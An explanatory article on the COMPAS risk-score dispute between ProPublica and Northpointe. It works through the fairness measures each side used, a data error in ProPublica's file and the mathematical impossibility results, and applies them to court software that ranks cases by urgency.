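# What the COMPAS dispute means for court software that ranks cases by severity or urgency

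## COMPAS, case-ranking tools and the measures used to test them

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit a new offense. Jails, courts, prisons and probation departments across the United States have used it. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, produced the first version in 1998. The program became widely known when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organization ProPublica, that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe analyzed the same data, from Florida, and concluded the opposite. The two sides used different measures of fairness, both defensible, and mathematicians soon showed that a score generally cannot satisfy both at once.

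Courts can also use scores to help decide which cases to deal with first. A case-ranking tool is software that scores pending cases and orders them, or suggests an order, for attention or hearing. It may rank them by severity, meaning how grave the matter or the alleged harm is, or by urgency, meaning how much harm further delay would do to the people in the case or to the fairness of the proceedings. A dispute over where a child will sleep tonight is more urgent than a large fraud prosecution that can wait a month, even if the fraud is graver. The output may be a numbered list or a set of priority tiers, which are bands of cases that the court treats as equally pressing when it sets dates. The main difference from COMPAS is that these scores affect who waits for the court's attention rather than informing a decision about a person's liberty.

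How much that difference lowers the stakes is debatable. In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) grade justice software by "equity risk", the likelihood that a tool will affect demographic groups unequally. They grade individual risk assessment, including COMPAS, as high and docket management and automated scheduling as low. But they note that scheduling errors can cause delay and due-process problems, and they give the hypothetical example of a scheduler that gives richer defendants early and late slots and poorer ones midday slots, which make them miss a full day's work. The low grade suits a program that fills a calendar, but a tool that predicts which cases are urgent looks closer to their medium grade, whose definition mentions prioritization and triage. Such a tool can also affect liberty, since a person placed lower on the list may spend longer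 in a cell awaiting a hearing.

### How COMPAS produces a score

In Broward County, Florida, the source of the disputed data, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they were booked into jail, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The program used the answers to give each pretrial defendant at least three scores, including one for recidivism (committing a further offense of any kind), one for violent recidivism and one for failing to appear in court. Each score ran from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. A sample Northpointe printout for a 2006 screening shows the scores as bars on a ten-point scale, above a longer profile of the person's criminal history and needs.

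A COMPAS score is a rank from 1 to 10, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new offense. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how the rank is calculated. The program multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a raw score. It then compares that raw score with those of a norm group, a reference sample of offenders that Northpointe sorted by raw score and divided into ten parts of roughly equal size. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87, and the ninth part covered scores above 0.40 and up to 0.60, so a raw score of 0.5 becomes a 9. Someone with a 4 has a higher raw score than about 30 percent of the norm group and a lower one than about 60 percent.

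Northpointe offered eight norm groups, four of men and four of women, drawn from prison and parole, jail, probation, and all of these combined. Each agency chose which to use, so identical answers could produce a 5 in one office and a 7 in another. Northpointe acknowledges that if the norm group consists of very violent people, a low score for violence need not indicate a low risk of violence. The company also says its risk scales are a way to identify high-risk groups and does not claim that they can identify which particular person will offend. It expects staff to disagree with the computed result in about 10 percent of cases.

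What goes into the general recidivism score is harder to pin down than it should be, because Northpointe has described it in several ways. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* names the primary factors:

- prior criminal history
- criminal associates
- drug involvement
- early signs of juvenile delinquency

An earlier manual, Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), lists the components as a Criminal Involvement scale, a Vocational/Education scale and a set of questions about drug problems. The Criminal Involvement scale combines four counts: past arrests, jail sentences of 30 days or more, prison sentences and probation sentences. In 2018, the company objected to an article in *Science Advances* that described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has only six inputs, and most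 of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the prediction. The 2012 guide counts 25 items behind the general scale, so each of the six inputs presumably combines several answers. None of these descriptions includes race or the values of the weights. The one formula printed in the guide, for the violent scale, shows each weight only as the letter *w*.

That formula has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance (such as breaking the terms of probation) and problems with work or schooling. Northpointe left out the current charge because it found that the charge did not help to predict violent reoffending in general. The guide gives the example of a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose record includes two arrests for assault, one for domestic violence and one for a weapons offense. He scores 10 for history of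 violence but only 3 for risk of future violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his risk score would be 8. The example is a caution against reusing such a score to rank cases by severity, because a COMPAS score does not measure how serious a case is.

The recorded outcome that a score is built to predict is called its target variable. For COMPAS's general recidivism scale, Northpointe used a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years of the assessment. ProPublica tested the score against new arrests over the same period.

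The distinction between deciding about people and ordering work was never completely clear, even for COMPAS. Northpointe suggested that probation departments use COMPAS's recidivism and violence scales to "triage" their caseloads and give the full questionnaire only to people who scored as moderate or high risk. Used this way, the score determines who gets an officer's attention first, which is close to what a case-ranking tool does.

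### Testing a score on 100 invented cases

Suppose a court has 100 pending cases, and a case-ranking tool gives each a score from 1 to 10 for urgency. The court treats every case with a score of 7 or more as urgent. Suppose also that somebody later goes through all 100 files and establishes which cases really were urgent. (In a real court this is the hard part. The arithmetic simply assumes it.)

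| | Flagged (7 or more) | Not flagged (6 or less) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Routine | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. Here 30 of the 100 cases are urgent, so the base rate is 30 percent. It describes the cases and does not depend on the software. Cases that score at or above the *threshold*, here 7, are *flagged* as urgent.

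The tool made 20 mistakes. It flagged 14 of the 70 routine cases and failed to flag 6 of the 30 urgent ones. The *false positive rate* is the share of routine cases that the tool flagged, which is 20 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of urgent cases that it failed to flag, which is also 20 percent. The rates are equal even though the numbers of mistakes differ, because there are more than twice as many routine cases as urgent ones.

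The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are urgent, here 24 of 38, or 63 percent. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases that are not urgent, here 56 of 62, or 90 percent.

Another measure is overall accuracy, the share of cases the tool classified correctly. The tool was right about 24 urgent and 56 routine cases, so its overall accuracy is 80 percent. This figure can mislead, because a tool that flagged nothing would be right 70 percent of the time and would be useless. Overall accuracy also counts a missed emergency and a needless flag as equal errors, which few courts would accept.

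Much of the COMPAS dispute is about which denominator to use. The tool wrongly flagged 14 of the 70 routine cases, so its false positive rate is 20 percent. Those 14 are also 37 percent of the 38 cases it flagged, so its positive predictive value is 63 percent. Both figures are correct. The false positive rate is a share of all routine cases and the false negative rate is a share of all urgent ones, while the positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that were urgent.

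Error rates and predictive values matter to different people. A family with an urgent case wants to know how often the tool misses urgent cases, which is the false negative rate. A judge who doesn't yet know whether a flagged case is urgent wants to know how likely it is to be, which is the predictive value. ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on the error rates, and Northpointe based its defense on the predictive values.

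#### Moving the threshold

All of these rates except the base rate depend on where the court sets the threshold. Suppose 18 of the 38 flagged cases have a score of 9 or 10, and 15 of those are urgent. The other 20 have a score of 7 or 8, and 9 of those are urgent. If the court raises the threshold from 7 to 9, it flags only the 18. The false positive rate drops to 3 ÷ 70, about 4 percent, and the positive predictive value rises to 15 ÷ 18, about 83 percent. But the tool now misses half of the urgent cases, 15 out of 30.

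Both versions use the same software and the same scores. They differ only in how far the court tolerates each kind of mistake, and no calculation can settle what that tolerance ought to be. Northpointe told each agency to find its own "comfort level" for each risk scale, and observed that rural justice systems generally tolerated less risk than urban ones. A published false positive rate therefore depends on the threshold someone chose as well as on the tool.

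#### Calibration

The predictive value combines all cases above the threshold. In the example, 63 percent of flagged cases are urgent, but the rate is 83 percent in the top band and only 45 percent (9 of 20) in the lower band. *Calibration* is a finer check of whether, among the cases that receive a given score, the outcome occurs as often as the score implies. If the vendor had told the court that a 9 or 10 means roughly an 80 percent chance of urgency, the 83 percent in the top band would support that claim, though 18 cases are limited evidence. If the vendor had said 95 percent, the scores would overstate the chance of urgency, even though the cases would be ranked in the same order.

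COMPAS scores are ranks with no stated probability, so this check does not apply to them directly. One can still test whether people who score 7 reoffend equally often in every group. *Calibration within groups* means that a given score corresponds to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group.

#### AUC

The remaining measure, the *AUC* (short for "area under the curve"), tests only the order of the scores and does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent case has a higher score than a randomly chosen routine one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an AUC of 0.5.

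The table allows a rough calculation. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 ways to pair an urgent case with a routine one. If the court knows only whether each case was flagged, then:

- in 24 × 56 = 1,344 pairs the urgent case is flagged and the routine one is not, which is the right order;
- in 6 × 14 = 84 pairs it is the other way round;
- the remaining 672 pairs are ties.

Counting ties as half gives (1,344 + 336) ÷ 2,100 = 0.80. Using which flagged cases had a 9 or 10 breaks some of the ties, mostly in the right direction, and raises the AUC to 0.83. The full range of scores also gave a higher result in the real data. ProPublica calculated concordance, a close relative of the AUC, and got 63.6 percent with the labels low, medium and high and 66.4 percent with the full range from 1 to 10.

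The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 from studies in Michigan, New York and California, most of them Northpointe's own. It classes 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate accuracy and 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong, and equivant later called 0.70 the increasingly accepted standard for criminal justice tools. At an AUC of 0.70, ties aside, about three pairs in ten are in the wrong order.

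The AUC suits a case-ranking tool better than accuracy at a single threshold does, because it measures order, but it has limitations. It does not test calibration, since doubling every score would leave it unchanged. A single AUC for the whole docket also does not show whether the tool orders one group's cases worse than another's, or whether it tends to place one group's routine cases above another group's urgent ones. Finally, the AUC gives every misordered pair the same weight, wherever it is on the list. Swapping the cases in 2nd and 3rd place lowers the AUC exactly as much as swapping those in 10th and 11th, if each swap puts a routine case ahead of an urgent one. For a court that can hear ten cases this week, the first swap makes almost no difference, while the second delays an urgent case until the following week.

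## What ProPublica and Northpointe found in the Broward County data

ProPublica picked Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial, and lies in a state with strong open-records laws. Through a records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed with COMPAS there in 2013 and 2014. The reporters discarded assessments from probation, parole and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, covering the period up to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

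ProPublica counted a new arrest toward its two-year outcome only if the offense came after the one that led to the score and resulted in a jail booking. It did not count traffic tickets, violations of some municipal ordinances or arrests for missing a court date. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, but Northpointe's reanalysis used the same outcome.

For its main tables, ProPublica meant to keep only people with at least two years of follow-up, and it ended up with 7,214. The selection contained a mistake that nobody pointed out publicly until 2019. The sheriff's office classified 3,696 of these people as Black and 2,454 as white. ProPublica merged COMPAS's medium and high categories into "higher risk", so anyone with a score of 5 or more counts as flagged.

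### One set of errors, two denominators

| Black defendants | No new arrest | New arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 4) | 990 | 532 | 1,522 |
| Medium or high (5 to 10) | 805 | 1,369 | 2,174 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,901 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | No new arrest | New arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 4) | 1,139 | 461 | 1,600 |
| Medium or high (5 to 10) | 349 | 505 | 854 |
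| Total | 1,488 | 966 | 2,454 |

Angwin and colleagues opened their article with two people who illustrate the errors. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had grabbed a child's bicycle and dropped it when the owner's mother shouted, scored 8 and had no new charges in the next two years. Hers is the kind of case counted among the 805 Black defendants who scored higher and had no new arrest. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old caught shoplifting, had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He scored 3 and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse, the kind of case counted among the 461 white defendants who scored low and had a new arrest. The charge of bias depends on each group's error rates. The two cases are not evidence of a racial pattern, because 532 Black defendants also scored low and had a new arrest, and 349 white defendants scored higher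 and had none.

ProPublica compared error rates among defendants who had the same outcome. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 805, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged 349, or 23.5 percent. False negatives were more common among white defendants. Among people who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had given a low score to 532 of 1,901 Black defendants, a false negative rate of 28.0 percent, and to 461 of 966 white defendants, or 47.7 percent. COMPAS therefore fell far short of *error-rate balance*, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

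The separate score for violent crime had the same pattern. Its false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 percent, respectively. It was also much less predictive, since only about one in five people it flagged was later arrested for a violent offense.

Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a 37-page report, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, the company's web summary, mainly argues that ProPublica used statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that the correct statistics do not support the charge of bias. Northpointe considered the correct statistics to be those calculated along the table's rows, such as the share of flagged defendants who had no new arrest. That share was 805 of 2,174 for Black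 defendants (37 percent) and 349 of 854 for white defendants (41 percent). The positive predictive values are therefore 63 and 59 percent, which Northpointe judged close enough to call *predictive parity*, meaning equal positive predictive values across groups.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, but no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Share of all those with no new arrest (ProPublica) | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23.5% |
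| Share of all those flagged (Northpointe) | 805 ÷ 2,174 = 37.0% | 349 ÷ 854 = 40.9% |

So the two sides agreed on how many people COMPAS had wrongly flagged but divided that number by different totals. The rate for Black defendants is nearly twice the rate for white defendants using ProPublica's total, but slightly lower using Northpointe's.

These error rates are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them. The table in *Machine Bias* put the 44.9 percent in a row headed "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", which many readers would take to mean that 45 percent of the Black defendants labeled higher risk did not reoffend. The true share is 37 percent. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had presented one kind of error as the other, and ProPublica denied it in a point-by-point technical response. But in the general reply that accompanied that response, ProPublica wrote that 45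 percent of higher-risk Black defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23 percent of white defendants with comparable scores. That sentence is wrong because it describes Northpointe's statistic but gives the numbers for ProPublica's, though the numbers themselves were calculated correctly.

The best-known accuracy figure for COMPAS comes from ProPublica, which reported that it predicted recidivism correctly 61 percent of the time. That figure is actually the positive predictive value, meaning that 2,035 of the 3,317 defendants of all races who scored medium or high were arrested again. Overall accuracy, which also counts the people who scored low and had no new arrest, was 65 percent.

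### Whose question the statistic answers

Northpointe preferred its own statistics and dismissed false positive and false negative rates as "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It argued that nobody knows at the time of the assessment whether the defendant will reoffend, which is a valid point about how to read one person's score.

ProPublica judged the software from the perspective of a defendant who will stay out of trouble but could be marked as a risk anyway. Among people in Broward County who stayed out of trouble, the software had marked 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as risks. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

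Northpointe's dismissal of error rates was also hard to reconcile with its other statements. Hamilton (2019), a criminologist and legal scholar, conducted an outside review of the dispute in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*. She found that Northpointe cited similar error rates across groups in a California county as evidence of fairness in its 2017 guide to COMPAS. Northpointe had named the two kinds of statistic "Model Errors" and "Target Population Errors", but Hamilton could find neither phrase in its publicly available documents from before the dispute. These points don't make the predictive values wrong, but they suggest that the company regarded error rates as a legitimate test when the results were favorable.

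#### Equal AUCs

Northpointe's other argument, which it called "accuracy equity", was that the score ranked people equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.69 for both Black and white defendants. ProPublica had found similar results with its own measure of ranking, 62.3 percent for Black defendants and 62.5 percent for white defendants.

Hamilton objects that the AUC is itself made up of error rates. To compute it, an analyst sets the threshold at every possible score, plots the share of recidivists correctly flagged against the false positive rate, and measures the area under the curve. ProPublica complained more narrowly that Northpointe's smoothed curves hid differences between the groups. Smoothed curves suit a continuous measurement, but COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

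ProPublica's finding would stand even if the two curves were identical, because the same threshold can put the two groups at different points on the curve. With a threshold of 5, COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black recidivists, with a false positive rate of 45 percent, and 52 percent of white recidivists, with a false positive rate of 23 percent. An AUC averages over all thresholds, so it cannot show this difference.

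#### Base rates

In these data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting that gap. ProPublica replied that it had controlled for recidivism in a regression, and pointed to its likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio divides the share of recidivists that a test flags by the share of non-recidivists that it flags. The ratio was about 2.2 for white defendants and 1.6 for Black defendants, so being flagged raised the odds of a new arrest more for white defendants than for Black defendants.

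ProPublica's own tables show that 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants with higher scores. Its conclusion that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one therefore does not follow. A white defendant's odds of reoffending more than double with a higher score, but they start lower than a Black defendant's.

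### The merged threshold

Northpointe objected that merging the medium and high categories inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica said it had followed the company's own user guide, in which Northpointe wrote that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. ProPublica had also tried flagging only the high scores, which lowered the false positive rates to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants but increased the ratio between them.

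Three criminologists took up the same question in September 2016. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in the journal *Federal Probation*, reanalyzed 5,278 of ProPublica's Black and white defendants. They argued that a three-category instrument needs testing at both possible cuts, and did so. (Their sample leaves out some of the people in ProPublica's tables, so the figures for the lower threshold differ a little.)

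| | Medium and high flagged: Black | Medium and high flagged: white | Only high flagged: Black | Only high flagged: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Share of flagged with no new arrest | 35% | 41% | 25% | 27% |

Flores and colleagues say that raising the threshold gives somewhat different results and conclusions. Far fewer people in either group are falsely flagged, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 20 percentage points to 9. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from about two to about three, and the false negative rate remains much higher for white defendants. The predictive values stay close at both thresholds. The merged category does produce more false positives, as Northpointe argued, but ProPublica was right that merging did not create the disparity.

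The threshold matters more to another of ProPublica's arguments, that COMPAS put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk category (59 percent, when only 51 percent had a new arrest) and too few white defendants (35 percent, when 39 percent had one). If only high scores are flagged, the proportions in the rejoinder's sample are 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants. Both are far below the group's arrest rate, so by the same reasoning COMPAS would be underestimating risk for both groups. The argument wrongly assumes that a medium score is a prediction of arrest. Flores and colleagues compare the scores to car insurance, where an actuary puts drivers in bands of risk without claiming to know which of them will crash. In their sample, 53 percent of white defendants and 56 percent of Black defendants with medium scores had a new arrest.

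### "45 percent more likely"

ProPublica's other headline finding was that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score rather than a low one, after adjusting for sex, age group, number of prior offenses, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person had a new arrest within the following two years. ProPublica got this figure by running a logistic regression on data from 6,172 people. A logistic regression estimates how each of several factors affects the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same.

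ProPublica's published coefficients reproduce the 45 percent figure for one particular kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no priors and no new arrest. The model gives him an 18 percent chance of a higher score if he is white and a 26 percent chance if he is Black, which is about 45 percent more. If he has five priors and a new arrest instead, the chances are 62 and 73 percent, a relative difference of about 17 percent. The model assumes that being Black raises the odds of a higher score by about 60 percent in both cases, but the same increase in odds produces a smaller percentage increase in probability when the probability is already high.

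Northpointe said ProPublica had misspecified the model and miscalculated the ratios. Flores and colleagues objected that the model was backward because it used the later arrest to predict the earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was associated with a high score when other characteristics were the same, not trying to predict who would reoffend.

That is a legitimate question despite the order of events, but there are limits to what the answer can establish. Whether a person had a new arrest is a crude measure of their risk, since two people with no new arrest may have had a 10 percent and a 60 percent chance of one. If one group contains more people with high chances, its members without a new arrest will also tend to have higher scores, even if the score treats everyone alike. COMPAS also uses information that the regression left out, such as drug involvement.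 So the 45 percent figure largely repeats the error-rate finding with some additional controls, and does not independently confirm it.

### The rejoinder's test for bias

Flores and colleagues reversed the regression, using the score to predict new arrests. They took their standard from educational and psychological testing, where a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. By this standard, a higher average score for one group is not bias if that group also has a correspondingly higher rate of new arrests.

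They found that, before accounting for the COMPAS score, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants of the same age and sex. The resemblance to ProPublica's 45 percent is a coincidence. Adding the score reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. They also found no significant racial difference in how steeply the likelihood of arrest rose with the score. A given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both groups. Their AUCs, 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, were close to Northpointe's.

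ProPublica had concluded that the score performed differently by race, based on a survival model, which follows people over time until a new offense and can therefore include those with shorter follow-up. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores. The ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The difference just missed the usual 5 percent level of significance, with a p-value of about 0.057. Flores and colleagues sharply criticized ProPublica's conclusion, because even trivial differences can reach significance in a sample of more than 10,000, and they thought a far stricter level appropriate. In ProPublica's own results, Black defendants also reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category, so the smaller ratio reflects a higher rate among Black defendants with low scores.

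Significance tests also cause some difficulty for Northpointe. Hamilton tested the gaps in predictive value that the company had treated as slight, using the same 5,278 people as the rejoinder, and found them statistically significant. The result for positive predictive value is fragile, because the same test on the counts in ProPublica's larger table gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. The gap among people with low scores is more robust: 35 percent of Black defendants whom COMPAS rated low had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. Predictive parity was therefore approximate, and the departures from it are awkward for both sides. Black defendants were somewhat more likely to have a new arrest than white defendants with the same label, so by Northpointe's standard COMPAS was, if anything, slightly lenient toward them.

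Flores and colleagues also argued that ProPublica had studied the wrong people. They said the recidivism scales were for people on supervision after their cases had ended, and that Northpointe had a separate scale for pretrial failure. ProPublica answered that Broward County mainly used the scores before trial. The criticism seems to apply more to the county than to the journalists, who tested the tool on the people whose release it was influencing. Flores and colleagues take no position in their rejoinder on the county's practice. They also say that they are not advocating for COMPAS and do not endorse risk assessment at sentencing, and they note that the article had not gone through blind peer review.

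Some of Northpointe's smaller technical complaints had merit but made little difference. ProPublica conceded that four of the 10,985 defendants in its survival data for violent crime had overlapping time periods, but said that removing them would not change the results. Northpointe also pointed out that the scores might come from different norm groups, in which case a 5 would not always represent the same raw score. ProPublica replied that it had used the labels defendants actually received, which were the ones Broward County's judges saw.

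### The mistake that both sides missed

ProPublica, Northpointe and the criminologists all missed the most consequential error in the data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date and found that the two-year file included 998 people screened after April 1, 2014, all of whom had a new arrest. None of them could have had two full years of follow-up, because ProPublica's records stopped at the beginning of April 2016.

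ProPublica had kept anyone with either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. If two people were screened in October 2014 and only one was arrested again before the records ended 18 months later, the file included that person but not the other. The file therefore had 3,251 recidivists instead of 2,253, or 44 percent more than it should have had, and a two-year recidivism rate of 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent.

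| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |

ProPublica's central finding holds despite the mistake. The false positive rates could not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and the mistake did not affect those people. The false negative rates could have changed but barely did, because COMPAS had flagged 62 percent of the 998 extra recidivists and 63 percent of the rest.

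Correcting ProPublica's mistake hurts Northpointe's case more than ProPublica's. With the extra recidivists removed, a smaller share of the defendants whom COMPAS labeled medium or high risk had a new arrest, and about half of the white defendants with those labels had none. The gap between the groups' positive predictive values also widens, from about 4 percentage points to 6.

Barenstein thought the error might have limited practical importance, and did not suggest that Northpointe had made a similar one when it built COMPAS. But the file had become perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, and most researchers who used it had not corrected it. A court that tests a case-ranking tool on recent cases could easily repeat the mistake. If it counts every case that has already become an emergency, but counts the others only after a full year has passed, emergencies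 will look more common and the tool's urgent flags more reliable than they are.

### Agreed facts and disputed standards

By the end of 2016 the two sides disagreed about few facts. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of both the Black and the white defendants COMPAS had flagged were arrested again. Northpointe did not deny that COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants. It called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica replied that this explanation was true but "not the whole story". Both accepted that the recorded rate of new arrests was higher among Black defendants, and both had evidence that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each group.

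Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what makes a score fair. Northpointe held that a flag should mean the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica wanted people who would not be rearrested to be equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their race. An analysis in The Washington Post (2016) by Corbett-Davies and other researchers described the disagreement as, at heart, an ethical question about fairness. Later that year, ProPublica reported in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that the disparity in errors resulted from how such scores are designed, because a score that meets Northpointe's standard will generally fail ProPublica's when the groups are rearrested at different rates.

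## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict

When base rates differ, Northpointe's and ProPublica's standards conflict for almost any imperfect score, including one that a judge assigns by hand. Two proofs of this appeared within months of ProPublica's article, one for flags and one for scores that state a probability.

### The equation behind the flags

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) links a group's error rates to its base rate and predictive value in a single equation. The derivation starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

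- The outcome occurs for pN people. The score flags all of them except the share it misses, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate.
- The outcome does not occur for the other (1 − p)N people. The score wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of them, where FPR is the false positive rate.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Writing the same ratio with the two expressions above and canceling N gives:

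FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any table of this kind. ProPublica's published counts for Broward County show how much each factor contributes.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product of the three factors, FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |

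If a score had the same predictive value and the same false negative rate for both groups, their false positive rates would differ only because of p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending. Those odds were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, so their false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high too. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black recidivists than of white ones. Northpointe was therefore right that different base rates make some imbalance unavoidable, but the base rates did not make this particular imbalance unavoidable.

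If the Black group's predictive value stays at 63 percent and its false positive rate falls to the white group's 23.5 percent, the equation requires a false negative rate of 62 percent. The score would then miss 1,185 of the 1,901 Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 532. Both error rates could match the white group's only if the predictive value changed.

| | White, actual | Black, actual | Black, with equal FPR and the same PPV | Black, with both error rates equal |
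|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 28.0% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 63% | 63% | 70% |

In the last column, the disparity ProPublica objected to is gone, but a flagged Black defendant now has a 70 percent chance of a new arrest, while a flagged white defendant has a 59 percent chance. A judge who knew that would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

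The column before it describes a worse tool than COMPAS. In the sample that Flores and colleagues analyzed, flagging only high COMPAS scores also missed 62 percent of Black recidivists, but it wrongly flagged 14 percent of Black defendants with no new arrest. However, the predictive value rose from 63 to 75 percent. Keeping it at 63 percent while flagging fewer people means choosing them less accurately.

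Equal base rates remove the conflict. So does a tool that never flags a case wrongly, because (1 − PPV)/PPV is then zero and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, however many urgent cases the tool misses. A court might come close with a simple rule, such as flagging every case with a legal deadline this week, if a deadline always makes a case urgent. The rule could miss half of the urgent cases in each group and still have equal positive predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates. But a larger share of the unflagged cases would be urgent in the group with the higher base rate. To equalize negative predictive values as well, the rule would have to predict perfectly, catching every urgent case and flagging no others.

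Chouldechova also calculates the effect of this imbalance when flagged defendants receive a stricter penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's gap of 21 percentage points, adding 12 months for a flag would give Black defendants who did not reoffend about 2.6 months more, on average, than white defendants who also did not. Her analysis covers only flags that lead to penalties. A flag from a case-ranking tool usually leads to an earlier hearing, so the gap in false negative rates matters more, because those are the people whose urgent cases the tool missed.

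### The proof for probability scores

A score can contain more information than a flag, so one might hope that the conflict disappears when a court uses the full range of scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They considered scores that state a probability between 0 and 1, and three conditions:

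- Calibration within groups: among the members of each group who score 0.3, 30 percent have the outcome, and so on for every score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score, y, in both groups.

The two balance conditions play the role of equal false positive and false negative rates, with average scores in place of flags.

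The proof starts by showing that calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If 50 people in the group each score 0.3, their scores add up to 15, and calibration means that 15 of them have the outcome. These two totals match at every other score too, so the sum of all the scores in the group equals the number of people with the outcome. Dividing both by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate.

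The average score is also a weighted average of x and y, since a share 1 − p of the group averages x and a share p averages y. Therefore:

(1 − p)x + py = p

Rearranged, provided that y is not 1, this becomes:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same for both groups, the left side is the same for both, so the right side must be too. The base rates must then be equal, unless y = 1. In that case x = 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1, everyone without it scores 0, and the prediction is perfect.

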